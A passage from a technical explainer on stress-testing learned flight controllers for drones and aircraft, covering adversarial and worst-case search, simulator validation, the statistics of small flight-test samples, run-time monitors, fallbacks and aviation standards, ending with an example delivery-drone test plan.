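Making a familiar disturbance stronger also can't show how a controller handles an unfamiliar one. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the two separately. In one set of 1,000 simulated flights, a control surface jams at a random moment, sometimes at angles between those used in training. In the other, the surface flutters for 1 to 10 seconds, a fault that was absent from training. Huang took a similar approach to turbulence, testing each policy in every kind of wind.

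### Combining disturbances

A drone that passes each test separately may fail when two disturbances occur together. The example drone can hover with a payload of twice its mass on a full battery. It can also hover without a payload after its top rotor speed has fallen by 20%, which reduces its maximum thrust to 19.6 newtons. It can't hover with the payload at that reduced rotor speed, because the loaded drone weighs 22.1 newtons.

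*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts a hazard analysis method to learned controllers. The analyst lists the control actions that could be unsafe in a given situation, then looks for the circumstances that produce them. In one example, a simulated drone had to avoid a tree. It succeeded in all 20 flights in calm air, although it sometimes passed closer than the required distance. In medium wind, its success rate fell to 55%. With only 20 flights, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 32% to 77%. A test with wind but no tree would show whether the wind alone was enough to cause the failures.

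The number of combinations to test grows quickly as disturbances are added. Five disturbances at six strengths each give 7,776 combinations, or 777,600 flights at 100 flights per combination. Testing only two disturbances at a time takes 36,000 flights, which is practical in a fast simulator but misses failures that occur only when three or more disturbances combine. Designers can reduce the number further by starting with disturbances that reduce the same safety margin. Payload, weak batteries and thin air all reduce spare thrust, while slow motors and late sensor readings both add delay.

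### Searching for the worst case

Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. If one flight in 100,000 fails, a tester needs about 300,000 flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A worst-case search instead uses the result of each flight to choose the next conditions.

In falsification, an optimizer looks for conditions under which the controller breaks a written requirement, such as "stay at least 1 m from every obstacle". The simulator returns the smallest clearance in each flight, and the optimizer changes the conditions to reduce it. A flight that misses an obstacle by 1.2 m is therefore more useful than one that misses by 5 m, even though both pass. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) speeds up this testing with a trained model that estimates the clearance for a proposed obstacle layout using far less computation than a full simulation.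 The method ranked first against the entries in the 2024 and 2025 drone-testing competitions and second against those in 2026.

A search that may choose any disturbance will often find a hurricane, which isn't useful. *Adaptive Stress Testing* looks for the most likely path to failure instead. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbance x at each step and tries to maximize

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

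over flights that end in failure, where p is the assumed probability of each disturbance. Suppose the disturbances follow a normal distribution and are independent from one step to the next. Ten pushes of one standard deviation each are then about 20 times as likely as nine calm steps and one push of four standard deviations. If both sequences cause a crash, the search prefers the ten small pushes.

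In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied this method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. It found more failures than the baseline methods, and more likely ones. The result still depends on p, because if p covers only the training range, the search finds rare failures only within that range.

Optimizers also tend to return many versions of the same failure. Once a search finds that a crosswind near a tree causes a crash, small variations on that crosswind keep scoring well, and the search may never test a delayed sensor. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) addresses this by training a generative model to sample from the whole range of failures. Still, no search can prove that a controller is safe, because a search that finds no crashes may have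 missed some.

### An adversary that changes the aerodynamics

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) used a learned adversary both to train and to test flight controllers. They simulated a 4.9 kg aeroplane with a 2.1 m wingspan, so the results apply only indirectly to quadrotors, but the method is the same for both.

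1. The aeroplane follows a figure-eight path at about 21 m/s, in steady wind of 3 to 7 m/s with added turbulence and sensor noise.
2. Every 0.04 seconds, the adversary, a small neural network, receives the aeroplane's tracking errors. It then changes the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and torques.
3. Limits taken from flight data restrict how far and how fast each coefficient can change, so the adversary can't simply remove the wings' lift.
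4. The adversary's reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. In training, the two networks take turns to improve while the other stays fixed.
5. For testing, the team trained an adversary against a separate conventional controller, so that it would not be tailored to any of the learned ones.

They then flew a learned controller and a conventional one 1,000 times each, with random changes to the coefficients and with changes chosen by the adversary. The table gives the average error over a flight and the average of each flight's largest error.

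| Controller | Average error, random | Average error, adversary | Largest error, random | Largest error, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 2.29 m | 2.77 m | 6.50 m | 8.02 m |
| Conventional | 4.98 m | 5.96 m | 9.90 m | 12.12 m |

The adversary increased every error by 20 to 23% compared with random changes within the same limits. It mostly held the coefficients at those limits. In one example flight, it began to vary them rapidly as the aeroplane left a turn, which suggests that such transitions deserve closer testing.

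Training against an adversary also helped, but only after enough rounds. After 500 rounds, four controllers trained this way had an average largest error of 6.5 m in the adversarial test, compared with 8.8 m for four trained on random changes. Each of the four beat all eight of the controllers trained on random changes for 100 or 500 rounds. But after 100 rounds, the adversarially trained controllers were the worst of all, at 10.9 m.

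The adversary had trained against a different controller, so its disturbances were probably not the worst ones for the learned controllers. Using the same adversary makes the comparison fairer, but measuring one controller's limit requires an adversary trained against that controller.

### Giving every controller the same wind

Al Tasim and Sun replayed identical wind, sensor noise and trajectories for each controller, so that none would look better than another just because it flew in calmer air.

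Replaying the same wind for both controllers also reduces the number of flights needed. Suppose their average errors differ by 5 cm, while each controller's error has a standard deviation of 30 cm across flights, mostly because of the wind. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 2.5 cm takes about 288 flights per controller in unrelated winds, but only about 29 if replaying the wind gives the two controllers' errors a correlation of 0.9.

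Their learned controller corrects the conventional one's commands. It receives a wind estimate from a separate network that uses the last six seconds of sensor data. They trained the controller in average winds of 3 to 12 m/s and generated the test winds from different random seeds. This checks whether the controller has memorized particular gusts, but new seeds alone don't take it outside its training range, so they also tested it at 13 to 15 m/s. The table gives the mean horizontal error in metres.

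| Average wind | Conventional | Learned, wind estimate set to zero | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 8 m/s | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 12 m/s | 2.74 | 1.68 | 1.03 |
| 13 to 15 m/s | 5.19 | Not reported | 1.30 |

The learned controller beat the conventional one in all 225 pairs of flights inside the training range and in all 90 outside it. In the strongest winds, a few flights with very large errors account for much of the conventional controller's average error. Its worst flight had an error of 47 m, compared with 3.8 m for the learned controller.

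Al Tasim and Sun attribute nearly half of the improvement inside the training range to the wind estimate, because the learned controller did worse when they set the estimate to zero. This test may overstate the value of sensing wind. The controller never trained in average winds below 3 m/s, so an estimate of zero in a strong wind is outside the range of inputs it trained on. A controller trained without the estimate might have done better than this one did with the estimate set to zero.

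The conventional controller was also a weak baseline. It has no integral term, so in a steady wind it settles downwind of its target. It also limits its commanded tilt to 35 degrees, and Al Tasim and Sun attribute its collapse to this cap. By their drag formula, a 35-degree tilt can balance the drag at an airspeed of about 28 m/s, which the drone would reach by flying upwind at 8 m/s in a 20 m/s wind. The learned controller adds its thrust and torque after the cap is applied, so it can tilt the drone further. The results show that a learned correction can help this baseline tolerate stronger wind, but not that learned control tolerates more wind than a well-designed conventional controller.

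The simulator also limited horizontal wind to 20 m/s, which removed some of the strongest gusts from the test at 13 to 15 m/s. Al Tasim and Sun acknowledge this and expect the learned controller's errors to stay bounded without the limit, but they did not test this expectation.

### Tuning the conventional controller equally well

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveling the Playing Field* that many published comparisons favour reinforcement learning in three ways. Researchers optimize the policy for the measured objective but tune the conventional controller by hand. They train the policy on the test task but tune the conventional controller on hovering. They also often give only the policy information about the target's future motion.

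Kunapuli and colleagues trained a policy with PPO and used an automatic optimizer to choose eight gains for a geometric controller, with the same reward and set of paths for both. They gave both controllers the next ten points of the path, then flew each one 1,000 times in simulation on a quadrotor with a fixed arm, tracking the end of the arm.

| Controller | Position error |
|---|---|
| Learned | 11.7 cm |
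| Learned, without the upcoming path | 40.6 cm |
| Geometric, optimized on the test task | 13.6 cm |
| Geometric, optimized while hovering | 15.3 cm |
| Geometric, tuned by hand | 16.7 cm |
| Geometric, without the upcoming path | 31.8 cm |
| Geometric, with an integral term instead of the upcoming path | 35.0 cm |

Knowledge of the upcoming path mattered far more than the type of controller. The best learned controller's error is only 14% smaller than the best geometric controller's. Comparing the learned controller with the one in the last row instead would make reinforcement learning look three times as accurate.

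The remaining difference depends on the task. The learned controller recovered faster from a large initial error, while the geometric controller settled closer to the target. When the drone had 1.09 seconds to catch a ball with the end of its arm, the learned controller succeeded every time and the geometric one 37% of the time. With 1.99 seconds, the learned controller succeeded 99% of the time and the geometric one 97%.

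Randomizing the drone's properties also helped the learned controller more than the geometric one. In tests on an ordinary quadrotor with ±20% variation in mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio, the learned controller's error was 11.9 cm when it had trained on the same variation, compared with 16.1 cm for a geometric controller optimized in the same way. The geometric controller has only eight gains, which leaves little room to compensate for an uncertain model. Optimizing both types of controller in the same way therefore narrows the gap between them, but learning keeps some advantages.

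### When the simulator is wrong

Simulator errors that are small in mild conditions can greatly change the breaking point found in simulation. The 48 m/s wind limit calculated above assumes that drag grows in proportion to airspeed. If drag grew with the square of airspeed instead, and the two formulas matched at 10 m/s, the limit would be 22 m/s. If the policy was trained with the same drag formula used in the test, it will also have adapted to the formula's error, so the test won't expose it.

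Kunapuli and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator whose motors responded instantly, then tested it in one with motor delay and limits on each motor. Its position error was 86 cm, compared with 16 cm for a policy trained with these effects. The geometric controller was much less sensitive to the difference, with errors of 23 cm when optimized on the simple model and 18 cm when optimized on the realistic one. The researchers suggest that the first policy had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which the delayed motors could not follow.

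A second simulator can catch such problems before a real flight. *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019) describes testing policies in RotorS, which models the rotors in more detail, before flying them on real quadrotors. In research on self-driving cars, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found that searching with several simulators at once was better at finding failures they agreed on. It recommends rechecking any failure in a second simulator, since one simulator can produce failures that others do not. The same software can also search for cases where the simulators disagree, which helps developers find errors in the simulators.

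Agreement between simulators is reassuring only if they are independent. Two programs written by different teams may still use the same drag measurements, or both apply wind only at the drone's centre of mass, and would then share the resulting errors.

Simulators can also produce false failures and miss real ones. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested drone software with unusual sequences of commands and mode changes. Field tests reproduced four of the six faults found in simulation. The other two came from differences in how the simulator handled the flight boundary and emergency responses. *HIFuzz* (2023) reports a software fault that appeared in about one of every seven real take-offs but never in the simulator. Rechecking simulated failures can remove false alarms but can't reveal a fault that no simulator reproduces. MonoRace's poorly predicted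 crash rates show that the same problem affects sensing.

### Measuring how well a simulator predicts

A simulator can be useful even if its error figures are wrong, as long as it ranks controllers correctly. To check the ranking, researchers compare how several controllers perform in simulation and in real flight. One common measure is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line. Another is the mean maximum rank violation. For each controller, it takes the largest real performance gap between that controller and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order with it, then averages these gaps over all controllers.

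Suppose three controllers succeed in 90%, 80% and 60% of real flights, and in 70%, 75% and 40% of simulated ones. The correlation is high, at 0.89, but the controller that ranks first in simulation is second best in real flights. The rank violations are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, averaging 6.7.

*DREAM* (2026) used both measures to compare three robot-arm policies on two tasks. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, with no ranking errors, even though the simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. With only three policies, a random ranking would be correct one time in six, so this is encouraging but limited evidence.

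The drone evidence is weaker. *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* reports a correlation of 0.65 between simulated and real position errors. The test used only one controller, flying a circle at three speeds from about 0.8 to 2.1 m/s, so it measured how well the simulator predicts the effect of speed. It did not test whether simulated results can be used to pick the better of two controllers.

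The accuracy of a simulator can also depend on the controller. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (2023) compared ten simulated and ten real runs for each of the top three entries. The slowest entry took about 21 seconds and had the smallest difference between simulated and real positions. One entry that finished in about 11 seconds matched its simulation almost as well, but another of similar speed fell a few seconds behind its simulation on the real drone. Even if the simulator had been validated with either of the other two entries, its prediction for this one would have been misleading.

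## Flight tests and the limits they can justify

Real flights can expose faults that nobody thought to simulate, such as the camera interference that bending cables caused in MonoRace. But a team that manages 30 flights a day needs more than a month to fly 1,000 tests, so it has to choose the conditions carefully and be realistic about how much a small number of flights can prove.

### From a net to the open air

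It makes sense to change one thing at a time and leave the conditions that are hardest to control until last.

| Stage | Faults it can expose | Faults it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Netted or tethered flight | Swapped motors, late commands, vibration, overheating | Drag at high speed, position drift over long distances |
| Fans or a wind tunnel | Twisting forces and unequal rotor thrust missing from the simulator | Gusts larger than the test area, swirling air behind buildings |
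| Added payloads and damaged propellers | Too little spare thrust, slow adaptation, trouble with swinging loads | Damage that grows over months of use |
| Changed light | Missed landmarks, blurred images, a drifting position estimate | Fog, drops on the lens, unfamiliar scenery |
| Outdoor flight with logged weather | Combinations that nobody planned | Weather that didn't occur during the tests |

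The safety equipment can affect the flight. A 3 m tether at 25 grams per metre weighs 75 grams, a tenth of the mass of Zhang and colleagues' example drone, and the drone carries more of that weight as it climbs. A net adds no weight but limits speed. With 6 m of room, a drone that accelerates and brakes at 1 g reaches at most 7.7 m/s.

Before a fan test, the team needs to measure the airflow wherever the drone will fly, because fans produce uneven wind that weakens with distance. A drone that crosses a 2 m wide stream at 5 m/s spends 0.4 seconds in it, so the crossing tests its response to a gust. To test its response to steady wind, the team has to keep the drone in the stream, as in Caltech's wind-tunnel flights.

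The team also needs to measure each fault before a flight with that fault can support an operating limit. For a chipped propeller, they could measure the loss of thrust on a test stand and report that the drone flew with one rotor producing 20% less thrust. The team should increase the payload in small steps, then move it off-centre, then release it in flight.

During the lighting tests, motion capture can record the drone's actual position while the drone flies on its own estimate. Comparing the two shows whether the estimate was bad, even if the drone completes the test by luck.

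Outdoors, the team can't choose the weather, so it has to log the wind at the drone's height. Engineers often assume that wind speed over open ground grows with the seventh root of height, so a reading of 8 m/s at 2 m implies about 12.7 m/s at 50 m. The team also has to log the drone's tracking error, which was missing from RAPTOR's outdoor results.

### What a few dozen flights prove

If a drone succeeds in a fraction p of n flights, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate. With z = 1.96, the interval is

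[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MonoRace's M23 policy, 38 successes in 43 flights | 88% | 76% to 95% |
| Swift, 15 wins in 25 races | 60% | 41% to 77% |

M23 might therefore fail in one flight in 20 or in nearly one in four. It was also the most reliable of six policies, and selecting the best one after the flights tends to overstate its reliability. The interval for Swift's win rate includes 50%, so its 15 wins don't establish that it would beat these pilots more often than not. Its fastest time is still a valid record, since that requires only one race.

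M23's success rate would be higher without the failures that Bahnam and colleagues attribute to development or hardware problems, but hardware can also fail on an operator's drone. The team has to decide before testing which failures count.

The intervals assume that the flights are independent, but flights on the same day share the wind, the drone and any loose screws. If flights come in groups of m and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, then n flights carry about as much information as

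n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.3, ten flights on each of five days are worth only about 14 independent flights.

Small samples are even weaker evidence that a change helped. MonoRace's M17 policy completed two of four flights before the accelerometer fix and all three afterwards. Suppose the fix did nothing, and two of those seven flights were going to crash anyway. The chance that both crashes would fall among the first four is

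4/7 × 3/6 = 2/7, or 29%.

The flight counts alone therefore don't establish an improvement. Given the same two crashes before the fix, the team would have needed 12 crash-free flights after it to bring this probability down to 5%. The team's replay of the flight logs is better evidence that the fix worked.

Small improvements take far more flights to confirm. A team needs about 435 flights with each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 90% to 95% at the usual 5% significance level.

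### Zero crashes in n flights

A test without crashes still leaves room for a substantial crash rate. If each flight has a probability q of crashing, the chance of n flights without a crash is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest crash rate that a 95% test can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, which gives q ≈ 3/n.

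| Flights without a crash | Crash rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The approximation is slightly too high for small n (30% instead of 26% for ten flights). The limit is about 4.7/n after one crash and 6.3/n after two. These figures apply only to conditions like those in the test.

### Adding flights after seeing the results

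Suppose a team plans 300 crash-free flights to show that a drone's crash rate is below 1%. The drone crashes once, so the team extends the test to 475 flights, the number it would have needed if it had planned to allow one crash. The extension gives the drone a second chance to pass. If its true crash rate is exactly 1%, it has a 4.9% chance of passing after 300 flights and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension. The total is 7.5%, above the 5% that the team intended.

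A sequential test takes these extra chances into account, so the team can check the results after every flight. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one for comparing two robot policies that either succeed or fail:

1. The tester sets the acceptable risk of a false conclusion and the maximum number of trials.
2. Both policies make one attempt.
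3. The software looks up the number of trials and each policy's successes in a table of decisions calculated in advance. The table tells the tester to declare a winner or to continue.
4. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a decision.

The calculation spreads the permitted risk over all the trials, so checking early doesn't increase the total. The method needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. Snyder and colleagues demonstrated it on robot arms, but it works for any task with a clear success or failure. It can also compare one policy in two environments, such as a drone in still air and in wind.

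Comparing every pair of MonoRace's six policies takes 15 comparisons. The simplest way to keep the overall risk of error at 5% is to allow each comparison a fifteenth of that, or 0.33%, but this makes every comparison harder to settle. *AnyRank* (2026) instead shifts the permitted risk between comparisons as the ranking proceeds, and extends this approach to sequential tests.

For a single policy, a sequential test can take the form of a bet. Suppose a team wants to show that its drone succeeds in more than 80% of flights, and its simulator predicts 95%. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After a success it multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.80 = 1.19, and after a crash by 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. If the true success rate is 80%, the stake doesn't grow on average:

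0.80 × 1.1875 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 1

The chance that such a stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks, so the team can stop and reject the 80% figure as soon as it does. Reaching 20 takes 18 successes in a row, or 26 successes if there is one crash.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, use a similar method to build a confidence interval that stays valid whenever the team stops testing. The method bets against every possible success rate, and the interval contains the rates that the bets haven't ruled out. Simulators determine the size of the bets, and those that best predict the real results get more weight. Bad simulators make the interval wider but can't make it invalid. The proof assumes that the average success rate stays constant, so a drone that wears out during the test would violate that assumption. The examples use synthetic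 data, so they don't show how many real flights the method would save.

### Combining simulated and real flights

Simulated flights can also contribute to the estimate itself. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in many simulated conditions and repeat a random sample of them in reality. The real trials measure the simulator's average error:

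estimated real success = average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

Suppose a drone succeeds in 94% of 2,000 simulated flights. The team then repeats 50 of those flights with a real drone, which succeeds in 84% of them, compared with 92% in the matching simulations. Subtracting this difference of 8 percentage points from 94% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 86%.

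With N simulated and n paired real flights, the variance of this estimate is roughly

Var(simulated)/N + Var(real − simulated)/n

More simulation reduces only the first term. The method therefore helps only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. If the two sets of results have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the real results, so ρ must exceed 0.5.

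The team's robot-arm experiments fit this. In each case, it used 60 paired trials to estimate how well a policy handled different objects.

| Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|
| 0.72 | More than 25% |
| 0.59 | More than 20% |
| −0.05 | None |

At a correlation of 0.59, the interval stopped narrowing after about 500 additional simulations, because the paired trials then limited its accuracy.

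For drones, the method should work better for tracking error than for crash rates, which MonoRace's simulator predicted poorly. Matching an outdoor flight is also difficult because the team must reproduce the wind the drone encountered. Badithela and colleagues also used the same 120 or so objects to represent everything they wanted the arm to handle. A drone team makes a similar assumption if it samples wind at one airfield and applies the result to a city.

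### Competitions as outside tests

In a competition, someone else chooses the course, supplies the drones and records the results, so a team can't leave out its bad flights. In the 2026 AI Grand Prix, founded by the defence company Anduril, about 3,000 teams wrote software for identical drones.

The first two rounds were virtual. According to the organisers' AI Grand Prix site, teams could download the simulator with its course and practise throughout the qualifying period. The first course had highlighted gates in a plain setting, the second used a 3D scan of a real place, and neither had wind.

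Troha (2026), in *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*, describes the plan for the September round in California, where teams would fly their software on physical drones for the first time. Each team would receive four quadrotors with 8-inch propellers and fly two laps through 1.5 m gates in a warehouse, using one forward-facing camera and motion sensors. Teams would have several days to prepare. AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules* also let them refine their code during the round, so the event would test both how well the original software transferred and how quickly a team could adapt it.

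Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that the teams had not known the gates' exact positions beforehand. One team's drone flew into the first gate at full speed and broke up. The Czech team Remānguys had its drone find one gate at a time and pass through it cautiously. The team came ninth with two of its four drones still working.

Fifteen teams reached California through the virtual rounds, and teams with certain sponsors could also enter the California round directly. Ten teams advanced to the final in Ohio. A team can advance without completing every run, so these counts don't give a completion rate.

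The competition also does not test learned control alone. Troha reports that Georgia Tech's team, which placed seventh in the virtual rounds, chose conventional control because the team expected it to transfer more safely to real drones.

The rules for the Ohio final let teams train on the actual course before race day. The organisers planned to hold the final indoors and warned of possible camera flashes from spectators. It could therefore test reliability under pressure and some visual disturbance, but not wind, rain or payloads.

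### Turning results into operating limits

An operating limit is a condition beyond which the operator must not fly. It must be stricter than the harshest condition the drone handled in testing, because measurements have errors and conditions can change after take-off. Suppose a drone flies reliably in fan tests at up to 12 m/s. If the wind sensor can be wrong by 1 m/s, the highest acceptable gust reading is 11 m/s. If gusts at the site reach 1.4 times the average wind, the limit on average wind is about 8 m/s.

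Separate limits on wind, mass, temperature and battery charge are justified only if the team has tested the worst combination they permit, because several mild conditions can together use up a drone's thrust. Otherwise, the operator needs a table of wind limits that decrease as the payload rises.

Temperature needs both an upper and a lower limit because hot air reduces thrust and cold weakens the battery. A limit on light should refer to something the drone can measure, such as the camera's exposure time or the number of landmarks in view, because "daylight only" would allow a flight straight into a low sun.

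### Detecting that a flight has left its limits

A forecast can't guarantee that a flight stays within its limits, so the drone also needs a monitor, which is separate software that checks for trouble while the policy flies. The monitor can compare wind, temperature, battery voltage and exposure time with their limits directly. It can also check how much of the rotors' available thrust the drone is using. Heavy payloads, weak batteries and thin air all increase that share, so the monitor doesn't have to tell them apart.

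Another check compares the measured acceleration with a model's prediction, as MonoRace did to detect bad accelerometer readings. A large difference suggests that something has changed, though it may not show whether the cause is a faulty sensor or a damaged propeller.

The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and late detection. Suppose a monitor checks 50 times a second and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds three standard deviations of its normal noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, 0.27% of the checks will exceed the threshold by chance. A 20-minute flight has 60,000 checks, so it would produce about 160 false alarms. Requiring the difference to stay above the threshold for half a second would remove most of them. But in that half second, an unexpected acceleration of 4 m/s² would move the drone 50 cm off course and change its velocity by 2 m/s.

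The monitor also needs some information that doesn't come from the policy's own state estimate. If both rely on a position that has drifted by 3 m, neither will detect the error. A second position source can show that the two positions differ, though not always which one is right.

### What a fallback controller can do

When the monitor raises an alarm, the drone can slow down, leave the area, land, or switch to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers can analyse. The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still recover. A drone flying at 15 m/s that takes half a second to detect a problem and then brakes at 5 m/s² travels 30 m before it stops. It covers 22.5 m of that after the alarm, so if the alarm comes 20 m from a wall, the drone cannot brake in time.

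In a strong headwind, landing nearby may be safer than returning home. A drone with a top airspeed of 18 m/s flying into a 14 m/s wind moves at only 4 m/s over the ground, so one kilometre takes more than four minutes instead of 56 seconds in still air.

Switching to a fallback controller can't restore lost thrust or correct a bad position estimate. The fallback may also handle a narrower range of conditions than the learned policy. In Huang's simulations, the geometric controller survived winds in which learned policies crashed, while in Al Tasim and Sun's, the conventional controller failed first. The team has to test the fallback in the conditions likely to trigger it.

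If the policy fails in 1% of flights and the fallback fails 7% of the time, multiplying the two rates gives a crash in about one flight in 1,400. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a gust that the policy can't handle is likely to be hard for the fallback as well.

### What aviation bodies require

The industry standard ASTM F3269 covers this kind of monitoring, which it calls run-time assurance. The basic design combines a complex function that engineers can't fully verify with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers apply their strictest verification to the simpler parts. The standard doesn't set a wind threshold for a particular drone or prove that the drone's recovery functions will work from every state in which the monitor might trigger them.

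The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024. Under this guidance, which isn't binding, developers define the conditions in which a learned system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and monitor whether the inputs stay within them. The guidance covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, in models that stay fixed after approval. It excludes reinforcement learning, which trained most of the policies described here, and any policy that retrains in flight. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications that build on the guidance.

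European operators of higher-risk drones also commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. One of its safety objectives is that operators define measurable environmental limits and keep to them. The assessment doesn't include a formula for finding those limits for a neural network.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used more direct flight tests for some drones, including Matternet's M2 delivery drone, which it certified in 2022. Its durability and reliability criteria require the manufacturer to test the whole flight envelope, including wind, temperature, weight and altitude, without a loss of control. Once a drone has begun this testing, the manufacturer must report every flight that drone makes, which prevents it from hiding failures. The manufacturer must also show that the drone remains controllable at 5% above its maximum weight. These tests show whether the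 whole aircraft is reliable within its limits, but not how abruptly a policy fails beyond them.

ISO 5110 describes how to test the flight stability of multicopters in wind and rain. A standard method makes results easier to compare, but a team still has to test the combinations of wind, payload and sensor problems that its own drone may face.

### A test plan for one delivery drone

A hypothetical 4 kg quadrotor carries packages of up to 1 kg at 12 m/s. It has a learned policy and a geometric fallback controller, and finds its position with a camera and satellite signals. The operator wants to fly it in daylight, without rain, fog or ice, at 0 to 35 °C, in average winds of up to 8 m/s with gusts of up to 11 m/s.

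The first step is to calculate whether the rotors can produce enough thrust. The fully loaded drone weighs 49 newtons. If its drag in newtons is 0.06 times the square of its airspeed, flying at 12 m/s into an 11 m/s gust produces 32 newtons of drag and requires 58 newtons of thrust. The rotors can produce 110 newtons at 15 °C on a full battery, but only 70 when a weak battery has reduced their top speed by 20%. The drone would then need 83% of its available thrust, or 87% at 35 °C. It could still fly but would have little thrust left for turning, so the policy should slow it down in strong headwinds.

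After simulated stress tests, the team flies the following stages:

| Stage | Flights | Conditions | Requirement to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 40 | Empty and fully loaded, with a forced switch to the fallback in every flight | Every switch succeeds |
| Fans | 120 | Winds of 4, 8, 12 and 15 m/s; packages of 0, 0.5 and 1 kg; full and weak batteries; five flights per combination | No loss of control at up to 12 m/s |
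| Faults, above a net | 60 | One rotor with 10% or 20% less thrust, an off-centre package, a swinging package, an early release and a blocked satellite signal; ten flights each | The drone continues safely, or the monitor detects the fault and the fallback lands it |
| Light | 40 | Dim light, low sun, moving shadows and sudden glare; ten flights each | Position error stays below 1 m, or the monitor raises an alarm |
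| Outdoors, over empty land | 300 | Normal delivery routes on at least 30 days with three drones, including 60 flights in average winds of 6 to 8 m/s | No crashes |

The fan tests at 15 m/s exceed the intended limit and show whether performance declines gradually or collapses. Five flights per combination can reveal a serious weakness but can't certify that combination, since five successes are still consistent with a crash rate of up to 45%. Across all flights at 12 m/s or below, 90 successes are consistent with an overall crash rate of up to about 3%. For switches to the fallback, 40 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7%.

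If the drone crashes outdoors, the team stops, finds the cause, and either fixes the drone or narrows its operating limits. The team then restarts the 300 flights, because the changed drone is a new system. It also reports every attempt, because a drone that is tested repeatedly can pass by luck. If the true crash rate is 1% and the fixes do nothing, the drone has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

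Three hundred flights without a crash would support a crash rate below 1% across the tested mix of weather, as long as the flights are close to independent. For the 60 windiest flights alone, the limit is about 5%. These results could justify a limited service over empty land, but not one over a busy neighbourhood, because at 100 deliveries a day a 1% crash rate means one crash a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 flights without a crash. The operator could realistically collect most of these only in service, starting on the routes where a crash would do the least harm.
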